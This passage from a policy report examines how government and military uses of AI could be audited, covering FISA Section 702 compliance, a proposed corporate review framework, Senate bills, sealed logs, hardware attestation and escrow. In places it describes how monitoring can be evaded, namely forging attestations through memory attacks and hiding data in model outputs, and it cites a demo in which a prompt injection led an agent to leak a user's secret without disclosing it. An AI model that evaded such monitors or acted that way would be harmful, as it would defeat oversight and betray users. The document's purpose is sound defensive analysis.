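The filters also make the FBI's compliance rate less reassuring. A government fact sheet issued eight days after the ruling put it at 98.9%, and FBI director Kash Patel claimed a rate of over 99%, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* An audit rate covers only the searches auditors know about. Suppose they review 7,400 logged searches and find that 99% comply. If agents also made 1,000 unlogged searches without approval, the true rate would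 be about 87%. Nobody outside the government can calculate the actual rate, because the number of unlogged searches isn't public.

Delay weakened oversight too. The court did not notice the alert list for more than two and a half years. Auditors noticed the rise in improper FBI searches in about 2016, but the most effective reforms came in 2021 and 2022. By then agents had searched for the protesters and the donors.

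The public often waits even longer. The law required the government to release the March 2026 ruling, or a summary of its legal conclusions, by 13 September. Todd Blanche, now attorney general, told senators in July that he expected to release it on time. The government missed the deadline, and in October Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of hiding the ruling while it sought to renew Section 702. The ruling was still unpublished in early December.

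### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection continues because existing orders remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court keeps its power to oversee those orders. The Brennan Center calculates that the current approval lasts until 17 March 2027.

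By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal of Section 702 in the annual defence bill. Intelligence officials warn that a delay would put lives at risk. The government has said that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. More than 25 civil society groups want Congress to require a warrant or other court order before agencies search for Americans' private messages, and oppose adding the renewal to the defence bill without a proper debate.

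The future of the audits is also uncertain. Under the 2024 law, the Justice Department's duty to audit every FBI search for an American was due to end by 20 April 2026. Patel has said the FBI runs a "continuous double audit", but that is a policy, which the FBI could drop more easily than a legal duty. The FBI's internal auditing office has had more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 the bureau moved to place it inside another division and abolish its top post.

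If Congress doesn't renew Section 702, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target of this kind of surveillance. In June, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. An order like that might not require the court reviews and search records that Section 702 did.

### When an AI model searches the data

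The Section 702 rules could already apply to some military uses of AI, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The law defines a search by what someone retrieves from the data, and the 2009 ruling treated automatic comparisons by software as breaches even though no analyst had typed in the numbers. If an AI agent searched the collection for information about an American, the search would therefore probably need the same approval and leave the same record as a human analyst's search. The Justice Department and the court could examine both the approval and the record.

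The dispute over filters shows how an AI model could create a gap in those records. An analyst might retrieve a foreign target's messages with an approved search, then ask a model to summarise everything a particular American wrote in them. Under the court's reported reasoning, the request for a summary would probably count as a search for the American. But an agency might record the request only in a log of prompts, and an auditor who checked only database searches would miss it.

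The court's powers under Section 702 depend on how the government obtained the data. They wouldn't cover a model that analysed location records bought from a broker, or one that helped choose targets from satellite photographs. An inspector general or a congressional committee might investigate such uses, but would need the kind of records that made the FBI audits possible.

The Justice Department's auditors check whether an agency has followed the law and the court's rules, so they would have no reason to report a lawful search that broke OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms. This matters less when a contract allows all lawful uses, because the contract then sets much the same limits as the auditors check. A developer that wants stricter limits has to find someone else to check them.

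## Proposals for neutral auditors and access to legal opinions

Alex Turner tried to design such a check in the 25-page proposal he sent to Google DeepMind's chief executive before the Pentagon deal. After resigning, he published *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026), a version that any AI company could adopt. It sets two limits on what governments may do with a company's AI, creates a review committee inside the company and calls for a neutral auditor to check whether the customer complies.

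### The two standards

Under the standard on force, the company's AI may not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises "appropriate human control" over each attack, which requires forming an independent judgment. A system fails the test if it produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to evaluate, even if an officer formally approves each one. Turner exempts defences against incoming missiles. The standard sets no minimum time per decision, and reviewers would instead weigh factors such as the number of recommendations per officer and the quality of the information.

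They would need staffing records to do this. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that xAI's Grok contributed to work in Maven that sent over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That is about 21 targets an hour. Eleven officers on duty around the clock could have given each target half an hour of one officer's attention, while two could have given it less than six minutes.

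The other standard bars the company's AI from using bulk data, including records bought from brokers, to produce profiles or risk scores of people unless specific facts about them already justify an investigation. A judge must approve the analysis of each American citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, and of anyone else on US soil, even if an agency collected the data incidentally. The rules are looser abroad, and in war zones the military may use AI to identify people it did not previously know about.

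The profiling standard avoids the words "mass" and "intentionally", which cause problems in other restrictions. Checking whether a judge approved the analysis of a particular person is much easier than determining what an analyst intended.

Turner's framework would also require any use that might fall under either standard to run in the company's cloud, or on the customer's premises with a connection that lets the company monitor and suspend it. On air-gapped networks, the company would supply only narrow models for jobs such as translation, after removing other abilities as thoroughly as it could. Licences for these models would expire after 12 months.

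The list of jobs suitable for air-gapped networks seems too generous. It includes translation and speech-to-text, which an intelligence agency needs to process millions of intercepted calls. A narrow model could do this work without writing a profile, and the company could not see it.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a military intelligence unit has bought phone location records and wants to use an AI model to find people whose movements resemble those of members of a foreign smuggling ring. Some of the phones are in Arizona. The unit's lawyers have written a secret memorandum concluding that the unit doesn't need a warrant.

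Under the framework, the request goes to a seven-person Defense AI Review Body before the company signs anything. At least four members come from AI research and two from teams that work with government customers. The other is an outside expert, such as a lawyer who specialises in armed conflict. All seven learn which agency is asking and its stated purpose. Because the contract would allow all lawful uses, the company also demands the memorandum, but only its general counsel and the two or three members with top secret clearances may read it. The memorandum shows that the unit plans to search phones in Arizona without a judge's approval. The government's lawyers consider this legal, but it breaks the profiling standard.

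The cleared members give their colleagues an unclassified summary. If a majority doubts the summary, it can ask another cleared reviewer, possibly from outside the company, to write a separate one. The body normally has ten business days, and can take ten more. If it finds that the contract breaks the standard, it tells the chief scientist within two business days. The chief scientist or the chief executive can still go ahead, but must explain why in writing. If at least six of the seven members still object, or at least five when the dispute is about force, the dispute goes to a committee of the company's board, which doesn't have to act.

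Suppose the unit agrees to exclude phones in the United States, and the company signs. The model runs in the company's cloud, where software monitors for signs of forbidden use. The neutral auditor, whom both sides have approved, checks compliance. If an analyst later adds the Arizona phones back and the software detects it, the company must be technically able to suspend the service within 72 hours. The chief scientist and chief executive decide whether to suspend it.

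The company's AI staff receive a yearly report of how many adverse findings were made and how many leaders overrode. An employee working on the project can ask about its status and can decline to continue if leaders have overridden a finding. The company decides what, if anything, to tell the public. A company lawyer attends the body's meetings so that its records count as confidential legal advice, although a court may not agree that they do.

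If the government refuses to show the memorandum, the framework requires the company to decline the contract, and the unit can try a competitor. If the government signs but later obstructs the monitoring or the audit, the company must suspend its AI within 15 days unless it regains access. The framework has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two sides over the choice of auditor.

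Turner describes the review body in detail, including how service on it should count towards promotion, but he gives the auditor only two sentences. He doesn't specify who pays the auditor, which records the auditor can demand or who receives the findings. He designed the framework mainly to constrain his own employer, Google. He expected its cloud division to use any loophole to push deals through, and he wanted to stop executives from quietly dismantling the review body. The framework is therefore a much more complete check on the supplier than on the government.

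### What a legal opinion can show

Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the government's legal opinions set the practical limits, so a supplier that hasn't read them doesn't know what it has agreed to. For example, if OpenAI had read the opinion behind the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of location data, it might not have misstated the Pentagon's authority to analyse such data.

Such opinions can stay secret for years. A 2010 Justice Department opinion approved the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen. The government killed him in 2011, but the opinion became public only in 2014, after a court ordered its release.

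Lawyers usually write a legal opinion before an agency acts, so it shows what they thought the agency could do but not whether analysts stayed within those limits. Lawyers may also approve a broad class of activity in one document, or write nothing about a use they consider routine. Turner would also require the documents from Article 36 reviews, which check whether new weapons are lawful and are named after the treaty provision that requires them. The United States never ratified that treaty but reviews weapons under its own policy. A review of a missile might not mention a general-purpose model used to suggest its targets.

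The government has reasonable grounds to refuse access to its legal opinions, since lawyers give franker advice when it stays confidential and showing an opinion to a contractor could weaken the government's right to withhold it from a court. A signed statement of the opinion's conclusion and the facts it assumes might be a workable compromise. In the smuggling example, one sentence stating that the search includes phones inside the United States would be enough for the review body.

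Congress may be a more suitable recipient of legal opinions than a company. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require the Pentagon to send lawmakers a classified legal certification when it asks to use an autonomous weapon that the bill otherwise forbids.

### Other possible checkers

An independent auditor with security clearance could do the job even if the company had no review body. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner calls for independent auditors, binding contracts and, eventually, legislation. To be useful, the auditor would need the right to see the logs and the orders behind them, and funding that neither the company nor the government could cut.

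*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that suppliers show they meet privacy, robustness and oversight standards before they can win a contract, and document the results in a standard form. Axios reports that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute has also called for better testing before deployment and more openness about companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Certification before purchase could reveal that a system keeps no usable log while the Pentagon still has time to demand one, but it can't reveal how the system is later used.

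An inspector general wouldn't need a supplier's permission. Congress could give the Pentagon's inspector general a standing mandate over AI use, much as it ordered the review of the FBI's searches. Just Security's comparison of the main Senate proposals mentions no such mandate. The defence secretary can block an investigation that needs sensitive operational or intelligence material if he judges that national security requires it, but the inspector general must then tell Congress.

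Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* relies on congressional committees. A senior official would have to approve high-consequence uses in writing, including support for lethal targeting and some analysis of people in the United States. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment in each category of such uses or, in extraordinary circumstances, up to 48 hours afterwards. Because this duty covers only the first deployment in a category, the committees might be told once that AI was recommending targets, then get just a yearly briefing while commanders used it thousands of times.

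Published statistics would reach the most people. Turner's yearly report gives employees such statistics privately, and the intelligence agencies' annual figures on Section 702 are a model for making them public. An agency could publish how many Americans its staff had analysed with AI and how many requests the filters had blocked. The totals would omit any use that the agency's definition excluded, as the dispute over the FBI's filters showed.

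| Design | Access to records | Independence | Technical skill | Freedom to report | Power to stop a use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's review body | Contracts, usage data and legal opinions, if the customer agrees | Works for the supplier | High | Executives get findings; AI staff get totals | Advises leaders, who can suspend service |
| Cleared neutral auditor | Whatever the contract grants | Both sides approve the choice | High, if chosen for it | Depends on the contract | None |
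| Inspector general | Broad, but the secretary can block some inquiries | Outside the chain of command, but the president can dismiss | Would need specialists | Congress, and sometimes the public | Recommends only |
| Congressional committees | Notices, briefings and subpoenas | Separate branch of government | Few specialists | Wide in law, seldom used for secrets | New laws and budget cuts, usually slow |
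| Published statistics | Totals only | The agency counts its own uses | Depends on the agency | Public | None |

Congress could combine the strengths of the inspector general and the committees by ordering the inspector general to hire AI specialists, audit a sample of uses each year and report to the committees, which control the money. This would work even if every supplier had signed away its right to ask questions, but it would depend on the president not removing an inspector general who issues critical reports.

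### The bills before Congress

Gillibrand's bill was one of several Senate bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require AI-enabled autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to record target selection, the system's logic and operators' actions in enough detail for later review. Cleared Pentagon staff could audit the technology, but those audits would remain inside the department. According to MeriTalk, the bill would also protect personnel who report AI misuse and let them do so anonymously. If the protection covers contractors, it could help cleared engineers at companies like OpenAI.

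Parts of these proposals went into the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, or to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that it would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Senator Elissa Slotkin had proposed similar bans but would have let the defence secretary waive the one on autonomous weapons, a provision the committee left out, according to Just Security.

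The draft's verification measures are weaker than its bans. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But an agency that deliberately used a working model to profile protesters would have no failure to report. Gillibrand's bill has a similar gap. It would require AI suppliers to report stolen model weights and dangerous model behaviour to the Pentagon, but its list of reportable incidents doesn't include a customer's forbidden use.

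The draft also gives much of the testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The Arms Control Association finds the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. The House version is less prescriptive. It would create an incident reporting programme and require the Pentagon to update its weapons directive, including the rules on auditability.

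Just Security criticises the Senate bills for giving little guidance on which records an investigator would need. Recent reporting on the school strike in Minab, for example, indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. A log could fully record the target and its approval but still leave out those warnings.

By early December, none of this had become law. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the full House's bill with the Senate committee's draft, and negotiators have since been reconciling the two. On 4 December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that leaders expected to release the final text within days, but the public could not yet see which AI limits had survived. Slotkin had been optimistic in June because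 the limits were in the committee's base text, which she said "means there's [bipartisan] agreement" (NOTUS, *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

If the limits are dropped, their supporters will soon have a better chance of passing them. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes that Democrats have also promised close scrutiny of Pentagon contracts. A Republican president could still veto a new bill, but committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his signature.

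### Why a statute might work better than a contract

Tillipman argues that procurement contracts are the wrong place to settle questions about surveillance and lethal force. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it without public debate. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance terms within days because of a public backlash, and they could weaken them just as quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, is also using its buying power to oppose limits set by suppliers. It has proposed a clause that would prohibit AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies.

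A statute would apply to every supplier and would also cover an open-weight model that an agency had downloaded without telling anyone. It would change what "lawful" means in every contract that allows lawful uses, so nobody would need to renegotiate them.

A ban by Congress would also help verification, because government auditors would have to look for any banned use. A contractor's employee who reported such use would have a stronger claim to whistleblower protection.

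The government could still interpret a statute in secret. Its lawyers would decide first what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means, and courts might never hear a case. Turner's framework would let a company drop one of his standards only if a law was at least as strict and independently enforced. The Senate draft leaves most of the checking to the Pentagon, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

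### Objections and replies

Every extra person who reads military records could leak them or attract foreign spies, and Turner's continuous monitoring would give one company a great deal of sensitive information. The usual answer is to delay the audit and keep the records where they are. An auditor could read last quarter's logs inside a government building and leave with only the findings. The Justice Department already audits FBI searches after the fact. But a delayed audit can't stop a use in progress.

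An auditor who needs a clearance also depends on the government under audit. An agency could withdraw an inconvenient auditor's access, and "mutually agreed" means it could refuse to accept an auditor at all. Turner tries to protect his cleared reviewers by treating their unclassified findings as the company's own work, and so beyond the government's power to classify. The government could reply that even the word "non-compliant", applied to a named agency, reveals something about a secret programme. His framework offers reviewers outside lawyers but lets reviewers stay silent if speaking carries a credible legal risk, so a determined agency might be able to silence them. Members of Congress and federal judges are in a stronger position because they don't need clearances, though an agency can still be slow to hand over its files.

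The Pentagon also objects that nobody elected the supplier. This is a strong objection to letting a company's review body judge military operations, even if its members are excellent. It is a much weaker objection to an auditor who reports to Congress, and it hardly applies to a limit that Congress itself has written. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that neither the Pentagon nor Silicon Valley should set the limits alone.

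The Pentagon has little reason to accept a neutral auditor, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Eight companies have accepted its terms for classified networks, so it can pass over any company that insists on an audit. Turner pitched his framework to Google partly as legal protection, citing a $42 million verdict, upheld on appeal in 2026, against the contractor CACI over torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. That may persuade a supplier, but it gives the Pentagon no reason to share its records. Several leading suppliers could jointly demand the same audit, though each would be tempted to drop the demand for a large contract. Congress can require an audit without the Pentagon's agreement by making it a condition of funding.

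## Sealed logs, hardware attestation and escrow

Auditors checking an agency's use of AI will mostly read records that the agency keeps on its own machines and could edit before the audit. Cryptography can make such edits detectable without showing anyone the log, and special hardware can make it harder to leave requests out of the log.

### How to seal a log

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes long. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one comma produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to reconstruct the file from the string or to find another file that produces it. Someone could still guess the contents of a short, predictable record, hash the guess and compare the strings, so the software adds a random number to each record before hashing it.

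Suppose an agency's system handles 1,048,576 (2^20) requests in a day. The agency could seal that day's log in four steps.

1. For each request, software writes a record of the user, the time, the prompt, the answer and the stated reason. It adds a random number and hashes the result.
2. At midnight, software joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288. It repeats this until, after 20 rounds, only one hash remains. Cryptographers call the whole structure a Merkle tree.
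3. The agency gives this top hash to someone it doesn't control, such as an inspector general or a court. It keeps the records themselves.
4. A year later, an auditor asks for one of the records. The agency shows it, along with the hash that it was paired with in each of the 20 rounds. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares the result with the top hash.

The proof in the last step consists of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total, and it reveals nothing about the other records. If the agency had changed one word of the record, the result would not match. Deleting any record would also change the top hash.

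Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design that needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. It also notes that web security already relies on the method, in public logs covering billions of the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. Sealing the log also takes very little computing time. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a system for small devices that processes more than 130,000 entries a second, so it could seal a day of the agency's entries in about eight seconds.

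An agency could still cheat by keeping two logs and giving one top hash to the inspector general and another to Congress. Cryptographers call this a split view, and the simplest defence is for the people holding the hashes to compare them. A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because a failing disk can also alter a record. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

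A more serious problem is that the seal protects only what the software recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a sealed log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If the FBI had sealed its search logs, auditors would have known that nobody had altered them, but the logs would still have lacked the searches that FBI agents made through the untracked filters.

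Researchers at MIT designed a similar system for secret court orders. Judges often seal surveillance orders to protect an investigation, and according to MIT News, the courts usually forget them. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, by Frankle, Park and colleagues, describes a system in which officials post a cryptographic commitment, similar to the salted hash above, on a public ledger when a judge issues an order. If the court later releases the order, anyone can check that it is complete and unaltered, as New Electronics' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* explains. Until then, the public can at least see that an order exists.

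### How many records an auditor must read

An auditor who can't read a million records a day can read a random sample. The agency has to hand over the top hash before the auditor chooses the sample, because otherwise it could alter the chosen records first. The choice also has to be random so that the auditor can't use it to look for particular secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a way for two parties who distrust each other to produce random numbers. Each commits to a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and software combines the two.

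If one record in 10,000 is a breach, a randomly chosen record has a 0.9999 chance of being innocent. The chance that a sample of *n* records contains no breach is 0.9999 to the power of *n*. To have a 95% chance of including at least one breach, the auditor needs that figure to fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

So the auditor has to read about 30,000 records. The number rises in proportion as breaches get rarer:

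- 1 in 100: 299 records
- 1 in 1,000: 2,995 records
- 1 in 10,000: 29,956 records
- 1 in 100,000: 299,572 records

The number of records the auditor needs to check hardly depends on the size of the log, so the 30,000 could be drawn from a whole year. At five minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours, which two people could manage. But a system with a million requests a day handles 365 million a year, so a breach rate of one in 10,000 would mean 36,500 breaches. If the auditor found no breaches in the sample, that would only be good evidence that there were fewer than 36,500 in the year.

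The auditor also has to recognise a breach when reading one, and an auditor who misses half of them needs a sample of about 60,000 records. If the prompts look innocent, as with the table of phone locations, no sample is large enough unless each record also includes the stated reason for the request and a reference to the order behind it.

The agency might also ask to withhold a few records as too sensitive even for a cleared auditor. That would sometimes be reasonable, but a sample of 30,000 records contains only about three breaches on average, so withholding three records could hide all of them.

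Sampling whole tasks would usually work better than sampling single requests, because reviewers would see related requests together. Software could also screen every record inside the network, but like OpenAI's classifiers, it would produce many false alarms.

### What attestation adds

An attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. Many processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt its memory so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read it. When the area starts up, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that is never supposed to leave the chip. A checker uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm the signature, then compares the hash with that of the approved software.

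On a classified network, the developer, the agency and an auditor could agree on a package containing the model, a classifier and a logger that records each request before the user gets an answer. The developer would encrypt the model's weights and have the key released only to machines that attest to running this package. Switching off the classifier or the logger would change the package's hash, so the machine would not get the key. This is the most promising solution to missing records, because the agency couldn't easily use the model without the logger.

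If the logger must record a request before the model answers, a broken logger stops the model, perhaps in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon would presumably want the model to keep answering and the logger to record the requests later, but that would create a gap that someone could exploit by breaking the logger on purpose.

Attestation could also reassure the Pentagon, which told a court it feared that Anthropic would quietly change a future model. A hash of the weights would show that the model in use is the one that government staff tested, but it would not show what the developer trained the model to do. A commentary in Federal News Network (2026) recommends attestation to agencies mainly for their own security. It argues that officials who approve systems for classified data would get better evidence from a continuous signed record than from paperwork and periodic audits.

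### What researchers have built

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a way to test a model when its developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions. Both load their encrypted files into a protected area on a rented Amazon server. The software runs the test there and publishes only the score and an attestation that ties the score to that model and that test. A user can later check that an answer came from the model that got the score.

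The prototype ran three standard tests on a small version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar server without protection and $0.12 on the graphics processor. By these prices, the protected version cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but this seems to be the figure for the unprotected server.

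Most of that slowdown came from running the model on a general-purpose processor, because Amazon's protected areas didn't extend to graphics processors. Newer hardware largely removes it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a 4–8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips, which shrank as the workload grew. For the later B200 chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of about 1–3% with a good configuration and 30–40% with a bad one. Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential.ai, has an interest in low figures, and they measured only how much the protection slows the model, not whether it works. Still, speed no longer looks like a good reason to reject attestation.

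*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest to what a developer would need. It was designed for the opposite problem, a customer's worry about what an AI company can learn from its prompts. The software keeps everything derived from the customer's data inside protected hardware unless it first records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the customer can read. In one demonstration, hidden instructions in a web page tricked an AI agent into sending a user's secret to a stranger. The agent didn't mention this in its answer, but the software recorded it in the log. The logging added 0.44% to the time the agent took on a set of realistic tasks.

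If the Pentagon were the customer, a similar log would let officials inspect everything a monitoring program sent to the developer. The developer could then ask for limited data, such as a monthly count of alerts, and the Pentagon could confirm that the program sent nothing else.

OpenAI is already testing a commercial service along these lines. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns of misuse across a customer's requests, while the content stays encrypted or on the customer's own machines. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more. Anthropic instead keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).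 OpenAI's approach would suit a classified network much better, but an alert reading "domestic surveillance, high severity" could itself be classified, so the company might need someone with a clearance to receive it.

Some methods prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without relying on trusted hardware. A complete proof can take hundreds of seconds for each query to a large model, according to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Their lightweight method commits to every intermediate step of a calculation in a Merkle tree and opens only a few at random. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports an overhead of under 1% for the operator with a related method. These proofs would expose an agency that logged answers from one model while using another, but they don't show why anyone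 asked the question.

### Why the building matters

In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks on trusted hardware, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both require someone to open the machine and attach a device to its memory. An attacker could then use the stolen secrets to make a machine attest to software it wasn't running. The weakness is in the processors' memory encryption, so a complete fix needs new hardware. Designers often exclude such attacks from scope, as *PAL*M* (2026) does in its scheme for attesting to the properties of large models.

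*TEE Anchor* points out that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack. This helps a bank that rents servers from a cloud company, because the guards keep attackers out. On a classified network, the guards work for the agency whose conduct the attestation is supposed to prove, so the agency can let its own engineers open any machine without the developer knowing.

Attestation should therefore work better against an analyst who wants to run a forbidden search, or a unit that finds the logger inconvenient, than against an intelligence agency that has decided to deceive its supplier. The analyst or unit probably can't break a processor's protection, but university researchers already have, so the agency probably can too.

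The manufacturer is another weak point, because every attestation depends on its keys. Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA both supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so neither is neutral. Cankaya doubts that rival countries would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on hardware from several manufacturers, so each party can decide which result to believe. But an attacker who compromised any one of those machines could expose the secrets that all of them were protecting.

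*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report led by researchers at the think tank RAND, says that skilled attackers could probably get around the security features of current AI chips. It cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security hardware. Replacing 4 million flawed chips, roughly the number that NVIDIA shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

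Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, to avoid having to trust the AI chips at all. The taps would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the checker, who could later demand some of the underlying data. Optical splitters would give the operator a copy of everything the checker received, so each side could verify that the other wasn't cheating. The researchers haven't built a demonstration device yet, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

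An operator could get information past the taps by hiding it in the small random variations of a model's answers, at roughly 0.1 bits per token. This gap matters more for surveillance than for the arms-control agreements the researchers had in mind. A huge cluster would need almost three days to smuggle out a large model this way, but an agency could hide a 5-kilobyte profile of one protester in about 400,000 tokens of innocent text, which a busy system produces in minutes.

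### Three kinds of escrow

Escrow means placing records, keys or documents with a third party, who releases them only under agreed conditions. Here, the third party could keep logs locked until an agreed event, require regular renewal of the key that lets the model run, or hold documents in case of a dispute.

With escrowed logs, the agency would keep the encrypted records on its own network and somebody else would hold the key. A court order, a complaint from a cleared engineer, an unusual number of alerts or a set date could trigger the log's opening. Software could split the key among three holders, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, a federal court and a neutral auditor, so that any two could open the log together but none could open it alone. An escrowed log would be most useful after a leak. After the reports about the Venezuela raid, for example, an investigator with the key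 could have looked up what Claude did. But a log that opens only on suspicion won't expose misuse that nobody suspects. The agency could also destroy the encrypted records, although the top hash would show that something was missing.

A renewable key, or licence, controls the model as well as the evidence. The model would run for, say, 90 days and then stop unless someone supplied a new signed code, which a courier could carry into an air-gapped facility. Turner's framework uses 12-month licences. The developer could hold the signing key and refuse to renew until it had seen an auditor's report. This would give the developer a remedy that Anthropic and Google lack on networks they can't reach. The licence check would need protected hardware, however, because an agency with an ordinary copy of the weights could remove the check.

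A renewable key is the kind of vendor control that the Pentagon rejects. It would give the developer the kill switch that Anthropic denied having, although the developer could use it only on renewal dates. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon could easily cite such a key as a reason to exclude the supplier. Even if the developer never meant to withhold a renewal, one could fail to arrive because a courier was late or a signing office had been bombed.

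Giving the key to an inspector general or a court would answer the complaint that nobody elected the supplier, but the model might still stop working at a bad moment. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which the operator uses a few designated chips to approve its own renewals, and the checker monitors those chips. If the Pentagon used this version, it could never lose access to the model, but the checker would learn how many machines were running it. The Pentagon would probably want a cleared official to receive those figures.

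Document escrow is the least ambitious of these ideas and probably the easiest to accept. A court or a retired judge with a clearance could hold the signed contract, the legal opinions behind it and a list of what the model should refuse. The two sides could also publish a hash of each document. If OpenAI and the Pentagon had published a hash of their final text on the day they signed it, the Justice Department's lawyer could have checked the disputed file in seconds, which would have settled the argument over whether OpenAI had agreed to supply models with "minimal refusal rates". The deposit would prove which text existed on that date, but it wouldn't rule out a later secret amendment.

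### The warhead precedent

Arms inspectors have long faced a similar conflict between proof and secrecy. To confirm that a country is dismantling a real nuclear warhead and not a dummy, an inspector would like to measure it, but the measurements could reveal the design.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that avoids this. (Barak later defended OpenAI's Pentagon contract.) The test compares the object with a warhead that the inspector accepts as genuine. The host country prepares two pieces of film, each carrying a negative image of a real warhead, and seals them in boxes. The inspector decides which box goes behind which object. Radiation passing through the objects then adds a positive image to each film. If both objects are genuine, the positive and negative images cancel out and leave a flat grey film, which reveals nothing about the design. *ZKPs*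 (2020) gives a short account of the method, and *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) develops it into a physical system.

A cheating host could prepare one film to match the dummy, but would have to guess which box the inspector would put behind it. The guess would be wrong half the time, and the film would then show a pattern that revealed the cheating. After ten rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection would be one in 1,024. Mathematicians call this a zero-knowledge proof, because the inspector learns only that the claim is true.

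Arms-control researchers have also designed forms of escrow. Glaser and Philippe (2017) looked for a way to get countries to commit to a list of their warheads before they were willing to show it, in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) worked out how a country such as North Korea could commit to a complete secret list of its sites at the start of negotiations, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The country would then reveal the list piece by piece as talks progressed, and inspectors would check each piece. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a working software prototype for tracking warheads under a treaty, but it hasn't been used in a real treaty.

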